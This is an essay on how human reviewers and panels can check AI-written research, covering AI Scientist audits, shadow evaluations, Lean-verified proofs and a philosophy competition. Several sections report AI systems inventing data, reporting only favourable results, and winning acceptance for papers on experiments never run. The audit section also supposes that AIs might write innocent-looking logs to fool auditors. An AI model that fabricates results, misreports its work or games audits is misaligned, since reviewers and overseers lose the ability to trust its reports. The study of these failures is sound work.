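The survey also describes ARIS, a system that worked overnight on a draft, ran more than 20 experiments, removed unsupported claims and revised the text in response to reviews. The draft's review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. These changes probably improved the paper, but the score came from the same reviews that guided the revisions, so it can't show how much of the gain was real.

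*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) examined how the first AI Scientist handled twelve proposed experiments. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, five failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers from the remaining experiments contained wrong or invented numerical results. The system also described established techniques as new, covered the literature poorly, and left some sections incomplete and some figures missing.

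A referee would never see the five failed experiments. Referees can easily notice an incomplete section, but if they have only the manuscript, they may have to repeat an experiment to find a wrong number. The system is now two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer coding errors, but referees will still have trouble checking the numbers without the code or the results files.

### When the reviewers had already done the research

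Kirgis and colleagues tried a different kind of review, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave each team's research question to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access, but it couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were refereeing it for a conference.

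Both teams rejected the agents' work. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, and the reviewers put their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and had proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken. But they tested those ideas weakly, on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and then claimed that the negative results refuted them.

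Unlike an ordinary referee, the authors had worked on the question for months and had their own results to compare with the agent's. They knew which approaches were promising, how much work a fair test of each would take, and what evidence would settle the question. A referee from a neighbouring specialty who reads that an idea failed may have no reason to suspect that the test was too small, but someone who has tested the same idea properly can see the problem at once. The authors could also spend days on a review, while a conference referee might spend a few hours.

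This knowledge may also have biased the authors, who may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They also knew an AI had written the papers. But some faults would have been obvious to anyone. The writing was dense, and both papers broke the conference's length rules. The experiment therefore shows that the authors were well placed to see why the research had failed, but not that ordinary referees would have accepted the papers.

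An assigned critic can find the right fault and still have little effect if the author is free to answer with a caveat. In the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues told the two agents to get AI reviews of their drafts. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors raised later. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

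Two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The organiser of a philosophy panel could borrow the method by asking a philosopher who has nearly finished a paper on animal pain to review an AI's answer to the same question. She would probably know which objections took her longest to answer, and could check whether the AI had dealt with them. She might also be unfair to a rival argument, so the organiser should give the panel her report as evidence to discuss and not let her veto the AI's work.

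### What the records of the work reveal

Referees can also learn what happened during a project from its records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave both systems a made-up task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could have learned the answers from the internet.

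In one experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly changed 20 or 30 percent of the correct answers in the test data, so a method that had learned the true rule perfectly should have scored about 80 or 70 percent. But the AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs and 97 percent in another. Luo and colleagues found that in these runs it had often used only part of the data it was given, or made up new data, and that its papers sometimes didn't say so.

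Luo and colleagues also studied how the systems chose which results to take forward. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method using one set of data and keep a separate test set for the final evaluation. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of an experiment, ranked from best to worst on every measure, then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that followed the rule would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the bottom-ranked version, but after the reversal it did so 49 percent of the time, because that version now had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

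If the paper then described only the winning experiment, that would be selective reporting. Readers would need to know about the other four to see that the winner's score was partly luck.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions on what to look for, could detect four kinds of fault. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the code and the logs, which are step-by-step records of what the system did.

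| Fault | Catch rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Catch rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test data | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
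| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4 percent of the time from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 74.0 percent of the time with the logs and code. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Liu and colleagues cite a larger gap from the version that Luo and colleagues published in 2026, where accuracy rose from 53.7 to 81.5 percent.

At the preprint's rates, if half of all projects are flawed, about 51 percent of those that pass an audit of the paper alone will be sound. That audit is almost useless, since 50 percent would be sound without it. If the auditor also has the records, about 76 percent of those that pass will be sound, which is a large improvement but still leaves nearly a quarter of the approved projects flawed.

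The test may exaggerate how much records help. Some faults were too rare to study, so the researchers planted them. To create leaks, for example, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers, so the papers may have contained no clue to the leaks. They also told the auditor which fault to look for. Human referees might get more from a paper than Gemini did, and newer AIs probably would too, but neither could find a fault that left no trace in the text.

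### Hiding the author without hiding the work

A blinded panel that sees only a rewritten argument is in much the same position as the auditor with only the paper. Hiding the author's name doesn't require withholding the records, but in practice the two often go together, because logs usually show that an AI did the work and may show which one.

An organiser can avoid this by giving the two jobs to different people. The judges would read the anonymous text. Someone else would read the records and report any faults to the judges without revealing whether the author was a person or an AI. For the crab argument, that person might write, "The author found three later experiments that showed no effect and did not mention them." The judges could then take the omission into account.

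For conceptual work, useful records would include the sources the AI opened, the objections it considered and the drafts it discarded. The number of drafts matters too, because the developer may have submitted only the one that an AI reviewer rated highest. These records would not show whether the argument's moral premise is true, so they would probably help less in philosophy than records did in Luo and colleagues' test.

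Records are also less useful against an AI that expects someone to read them. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may fail against deliberate misuse, or against faults that never appear in the logs. An AI could hide the failed crab experiments by not searching for them. If developers rewarded AIs for passing audits, the AIs might also learn to write innocent-looking notes. Separate software could automatically list the AI's searches and the files it opened, and that list would be harder to fake than the AI's own account of its reasoning.

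Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. This would help when people disclose that they used an AI system, but someone who passes off an AI's paper as their own could say that no logs exist.

### How editors have responded

Venues have mostly responded by limiting what they accept. In October 2025 arXiv, the main server for unreviewed papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, announced that its computer science section would accept survey articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. It said that generative AI had made such papers fast and easy to write. The rule spares arXiv's volunteers some work but relies on journals and conferences to do the reviewing, and their referees are overloaded.

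Philosophy editors have tended to deal with suspected AI papers one at a time. Daily Nous advises a referee who suspects AI authorship to pause, because the suspicion could bias the verdict, then collect a few suspicious passages and write to the editor. It advises against using an AI detector, since uploading a manuscript may break confidentiality and the detectors are unreliable. One commenter had read of a detector that classified an essay as entirely human-written, a fragment of it as entirely AI-written, and a smaller piece of that fragment as entirely human-written.

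Referees and editors can also disagree. An associate professor told the site about becoming convinced, after about 20 minutes, that a submission was mostly AI-written. The editor was less sure, so the professor still had to write a report.

Several philosophers said they could reject bad papers without deciding whether AI wrote them. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as both an editor and a referee, described them as going on for pages and saying very little. Kenny Easwaran had seen papers that set up formal machinery they never used, or promised arguments that never came. Rob Hughes would reject a paper for invented references or seriously misrepresented sources, with no further comment. This approach is fair to authors who write in their second language and use AI only to correct their English. One commenter pointed out that these corrections can make their prose look AI-generated.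 But the approach relies on papers being visibly bad, so it offers no protection against a well-written paper with a hidden flaw.

Another commenter, Matt L, thought referees should see authors' statements about their AI use, because he would check citations more carefully if an AI had helped with the literature search. An organiser who wants to keep reviewers blind could instead require careful citation checks for every submission.

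A commenter called Mark suggested rejecting a suspected AI paper without comments, because the author would only feed them back into the model to produce the next version. That version might be better. But if the author sends the paper to journal after journal, fixing what each set of referees noticed, the version that is finally accepted will have only the flaws that all of them missed. An organiser can reduce this risk by having some reviewers read only the final version, so that the author can't use their comments to revise it.

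Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such pressures could build up. Authors in the model choose between research designed to win acceptance and riskier exploratory research, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgments based on surface signs. As more papers are designed for acceptance, reviewers have more work and are more tempted to judge quickly, which rewards those papers. In the main example, as many papers are accepted after this shift as before it, but their total scientific value is 40 percent lower. Guaranteeing careful review for more than 75 percent of submissions would reverse the decline. The model shows how a journal could publish as much as ever without noticing that its reviewing had got worse, but the numbers are illustrative and can't predict what will happen at any real conference.

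### Referees who secretly use AI

Some referees already use AI for part of the job. Daily Nous cites a 2024 study which estimated that language models had written 7 to 17 percent of the sentences in reviews of computer science papers. Baumann and colleagues, in their work on rewriting, report a higher figure for ICLR, where a detector classed 21 percent of reviews as written entirely by AI. If those reviews were spread at random and each paper had four, about one paper in five would have at least two AI-written reviews, which the editor might count as independent opinions.

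In philosophy the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One anecdote is about the student whose more favourable report seemed to be AI-written. In another, Daniel Weltman wrote that he was 95 percent sure an AI had generated one of the reports he received.

Publishers have different rules on how reviewers may use AI. Oxford Academic forbids them to upload any part of a manuscript to a generative AI tool. Elsevier tells them not to use AI to help assess a paper or to improve the wording of their reports. Taylor & Francis lets them use AI to improve the language of a report, as long as they remain responsible for its content. None of these rules is easy to enforce when AI detectors are unreliable.

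In the site's comments, Brian Weatherson suggested that allowing AI could lower the average quality of reviews even if it improved some of them, because people who first used it as a double check might end up letting it write the whole report. A commenter called R.R. Urmason replied that a ban wouldn't stop lazy referees and would only keep conscientious ones from using AI to catch errors they might miss.

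An AI's report can be too generous as well as too similar to the others. A commenter called marketeer gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rough draft of about 5,000 words. The author knew the draft ignored a major body of literature, but the model missed that problem and called it publishable after minor revisions. The model also didn't mention that one inference depended on a questionable assumption, which the author learned only after sending the paper to a colleague. This was one test with a broad request, and another commenter replied that models do better on narrow questions, such as whether the premises in one section support its conclusion. But a referee who wants to save time is likely to make the broad request.

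AI reviewers can also notice a serious problem and recommend acceptance anyway. In Liu and colleagues' BadScientist experiment, AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI review systems accepted up to 82 percent of these papers, and some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. An editor who looked only at the scores would miss those concerns. A panel's rules should therefore require someone to investigate any claim that evidence was invented, whatever score the reviewer gave.

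A panel organiser can ask referees whether they used an AI, which one, and for what. If three of them consulted the same model, the organiser could count any point that came from it as one opinion and ask each referee for a judgment made without it. Referees are more likely to answer honestly if admitting AI use doesn't get them removed from the panel. The organiser could also run the model openly and share its report after all the referees have submitted their own. Referees would then have no need to consult it in secret, and the panel would still have independent first opinions.

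## Expert panels at work on mathematics and philosophy

Even referees who have years to check a proof can fail to reach a verdict. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. One part involved 23,000 checks, according to Kevin Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*.

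The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain it was right but couldn't check all of the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write out every step in a form that software could check. He and about 20 colleagues finished in 2014, and the software accepted the proof.

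The referees' confidence turned out to be justified. They could judge whether the plan of the proof made sense and test pieces of it, but they couldn't rule out a slip somewhere in the calculations, and adding a thirteenth referee wouldn't have changed that. Ruling one out took software, and putting the proof into a form it could check took more than a decade.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture ran into a different problem. The conjecture is that when a + b = c and the three whole numbers have no common factor, the product of the different primes that divide any of them is rarely much smaller than c. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. In 2012 Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, posted four papers that ran to more than 500 pages in total and relied on concepts he had largely invented.

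In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's proof with him and concluded that one crucial step doesn't follow. Their objection relies on a simplified version of the argument that treats several copies of a mathematical object as the same. Mochizuki replied that the proof depends on keeping the copies apart. In 2021 a journal at his own institute published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Some mathematicians accept the proof, but many leading number theorists still don't.

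More votes wouldn't settle this dispute, because the specialists disagree about whether a restatement kept the content of the original. A philosophy panel that reads only a paraphrase could have the same dispute. Its organiser could ask the author to approve the paraphrase first, but an author who wanted to mislead the panel could reject every version that made a flaw in the argument clear.

### Convincing proofs that were wrong

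AI systems make the referees' job harder because they can write wrong proofs that look right. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five fairly easy conjectures in their own field, combinatorial optimisation. It produced nearly correct solutions to three, and for one of those it found a different bound that refuted the conjecture. It failed on the other two. Feldman and Karbasi warned that its wrong proofs could look convincing until someone examined them closely. GPT-5 is now far behind the best models, which presumably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be no easier to spot.

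In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried something similar on a larger scale, in an exercise called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while people tried AI systems on the questions. OpenAI attempted all ten and at first thought six of its answers were probably right. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it withdrew its claim about one of the six. Google DeepMind had experts assess the answers from its own system, Aletheia. A majority judged six of the ten correct, but the experts disagreed about one of those.

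First Proof gave reviewers an unusual advantage because somebody already knew the answer to every question. Even so, one of the six proofs that OpenAI first judged likely to be right was wrong, and a group of specialists couldn't agree on another company's proof. There were too few proofs to estimate an error rate.

### What a proof checker guarantees

With a formal proof checker, people don't have to follow a long argument by eye. In Lean, the proof language described earlier, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so confident wording has no effect. An author can still leave a gap by using the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add a convenient assumption as an axiom. Reviewers can catch both by having Lean list everything the final theorem depends on.

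The largest test of this kind came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

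Experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge had a proof. Dozens of people compiled his code and got the same output. Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

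The mathematician Andrew Sutherland logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, whose AI also helped write the proof. With only his log, readers would have had to rely on the same company's AI for both the proof and the checks, but other people's runs remove most of that concern.

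Nobody has read the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was nevertheless 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, a level of confidence that Hales's referees needed four years of reading to reach.

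Mathematicians disagree about whether this is enough. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and expects the work of understanding the proof to begin now. They disagree about what mathematics is for, though both can accept that the theorem is true. In philosophy, truth and understanding are harder to separate, because a reader who can't follow an argument for a moral conclusion usually has no other reason to believe it.

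### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down by allowing infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. They took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

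The Lean code compiled, and most mathematicians accept that the theorem is true. But it covers a fluid pushed by a very specific outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, allows such a force in its official statement of the problem, but most specialists had been trying to solve it without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Joseph Howlett for *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Three other mathematicians soon posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force.

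An expert had written that official statement carefully, and it had been public since 2000. It still allowed a route that few specialists found interesting, and an AI searching for any proof that met the written conditions took it. A panel that fixes its criteria in advance should therefore also ask how someone might meet them without doing what the panel wants. For example, if an essay on animal pain must "answer the main objection", its author may choose a weak objection and call it the main one.

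Clay also protects itself by considering a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so nobody else could check the whole result.

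### Five physicists and a million lines of code

OpenAI then announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Proving its existence is part of another Clay problem. A panel of five physicists agreed to examine the material, which included a 1,147-page proof and about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

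They did this in about two weeks because they left the checking of individual steps to the software. A 3 November update by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, describes their job as checking that the definitions and the theorem matched the standard ones and that the code matched the written account.

That check found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it was built on. Lean would have missed both problems because it checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated.

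The Riemann and Yang–Mills cases differ in who wrote the formal statement. Alpöge had to prove a statement that other people had vetted. OpenAI supplied its own statement, so the panel had to work out whether proving it meant anything. When an author chooses the test, reviewers should write at least one test of their own before looking closely at how the author passed.

The proof was still disputed after the panel approved it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that Clay's description of the problem rules out existence proofs that show some limiting theory exists without establishing enough about its properties. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, so it was misleading for the company to present it as part of the prize problem. Arthur Jaffe, one of the five panel members, helped write Clay's description.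 The panel's verdict that the theory is Yang–Mills theory could be right even if Woit is right about the prize.

The panel also kept most of the material private for about a month while the company's announcement circulated. It argued that a short delay lets experts publish a claim together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. Woit replied, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the public already had the claim, and that withholding the proof only stopped others from challenging it. Douglas and colleagues relented on 25 November and released the rest, marked as unassessed. Both sides have a point, but the delay would have done much less harm if OpenAI had waited for the panel's report before making its announcement.

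### When the paper and the code disagree

A formal proof can also be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the wrong factorisation gives −1, while the true value is 1.

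They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn this proof into Lean code. It found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who knew only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound. In a second example, ChatGPT replaced a correct proof with a different correct one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives (rates of change) than the result has. The closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI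 grants that its models may have found two separate proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that removing every ambiguity from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This worst-case result means that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every paper, though it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully.

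In the polynomial example, the translator into Lean repaired the argument without saying so. An AI that paraphrases a philosophical essay might do the same, for instance by adding a missing premise because the sentence reads better with it. The panel would then approve an argument that the author never made. An organiser could test for this by giving the AI a few arguments with known mistakes and checking whether the mistakes remain in the paraphrase.

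### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, all by an internal model. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The company revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and a citation.

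The 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but this is not an error rate because many of the others had not been fully verified. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification. OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, so they don't show how well outside mathematicians would have detected them.

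Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If half of all the results were fully verified, a random sample would be expected to include more, so the checking may have been uneven across fields. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

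His suggestion would help any panel. At one working day per manuscript, an expert would need about three working years to read all 722 once. Sorting them by what software had already confirmed would let experts spend that time on the unverified half, and on whether the verified theorems are interesting or match their titles. The shared sign error is also a reason to start with the results that others depend on, since one mistake there can invalidate several papers.

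### Checking philosophy without a proof checker

Lean can check the logic of a philosophical argument only after someone has translated it. The argument for protecting oaks, for example, used "interest" in two senses. If the translator uses one symbol for both senses, the conclusion follows from the premises and Lean will accept the argument. If the translator uses a separate symbol for each, Lean will reject it because no premise connects the two. Lean can't help the translator choose between these translations, which is the hard part.

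Mathlib's experts could vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance because mathematicians agree on what a prime number is and what the hypothesis means. Philosophers have no agreed formal definition of an interest or of moral consideration. An author could define "deserves consideration" as "responds to harm" and prove in one line that oaks deserve it. The proof would be valid, and all the disagreement would be about the definition.

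Some philosophy consists of proofs. Gustaf Arrhenius, who works on the ethics of population size, proved in 2000 that any theory for ranking populations must violate at least one of several principles that most people find compelling. A checker could confirm a result like this but couldn't determine which principle to give up, and philosophers have argued about that ever since.

A proof checker also can't tell whether a theorem is worth proving. An AI might prove that no AI agent could satisfy five attractive principles at once, and that result might be a special case of one that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Lean would still accept the proof. Recognising the repetition takes a reader who knows Sen's work, so formal philosophy needs an expert panel, though the panel can leave the algebra to software.

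For most philosophical essays, the panel has to do all the checking. Its members can agree closely on whether a single objection works, as the raters in the LMCA project did, but they have nothing like the Lean kernel to settle disputes. A philosophical dispute like the one over Corollary 3.12, the step in Mochizuki's proof that Scholze and Stix rejected, could last indefinitely.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

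A panel of philosophers will judge AI-written essays in a new competition organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley and funded by Forethought Research. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. They could give the AI some guidance, but it had to generate most of the text. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

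The committee has twelve named members, the same number that refereed Hales's proof, and the organisers expect to add more. It includes David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and population, and Branden Fitelson, who works on probability and evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Daniel Greco, who have both described the weak AI-written papers they saw as editors, are also members. The others are John Hawthorne, Matthew Mandelkern, Rachel Sterken, Herman Cappelen, Cian Dorr, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney. Their specialties vary widely, but all twelve are academic philosophers, so an essay that depends on facts about crabs or forests might need an expert from another field.

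Every entrant must also submit a report on how they produced each essay. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the committee can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. The reports could help readers check the essays. If an entrant had an AI write 500 essays and another AI choose the best, readers would know to look for flaws that an AI reviewer would reward.

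The organisers' announcement doesn't specify whether the judging is blinded. It can't be fully blinded, because the judges know that an AI wrote most of every essay. The organisers could still hide the entrants' names and the models they used, which would matter if a judge knew an entrant or had a favourite model. They could also have the judges score each essay before reading its methodology report, then allow a second score. Comparing the two scores would show how much the report changed the judges' opinion of the essay.

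A strong winner would show that an AI, with some human help, can write an essay that leading philosophers admire. If the judges found nothing good, that would be evidence that current AIs can't do this, though weaker evidence if the $3,000 prize attracted few skilled people. The reports might also show which methods work, such as having one AI criticize another's drafts, although some methods may only correct weaknesses that the next generation of models won't have.

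The results can't show how good AI philosophy is on average, because entrants will submit their best work and the committee will choose the best of that. They also can't show whether AIs write better philosophy than people, since there are no human essays to compare. Nor will a prize mean that an essay's conclusion is true, since judges can reward an original, well-defended argument that they think is wrong.

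The competition also will not measure how often the judges miss a serious flaw, because nobody knows beforehand which essays have one. The organisers could find out by adding a few essays in which they had planted a mistake or left out an important objection, and telling the judges in advance that some essays would be tests. They could also add some unlabelled human essays. Both additions would take more of the judges' time, which may already be short. If 200 essays arrived and three judges each spent an hour on every essay, a panel of twelve judges would need 50 hours each.
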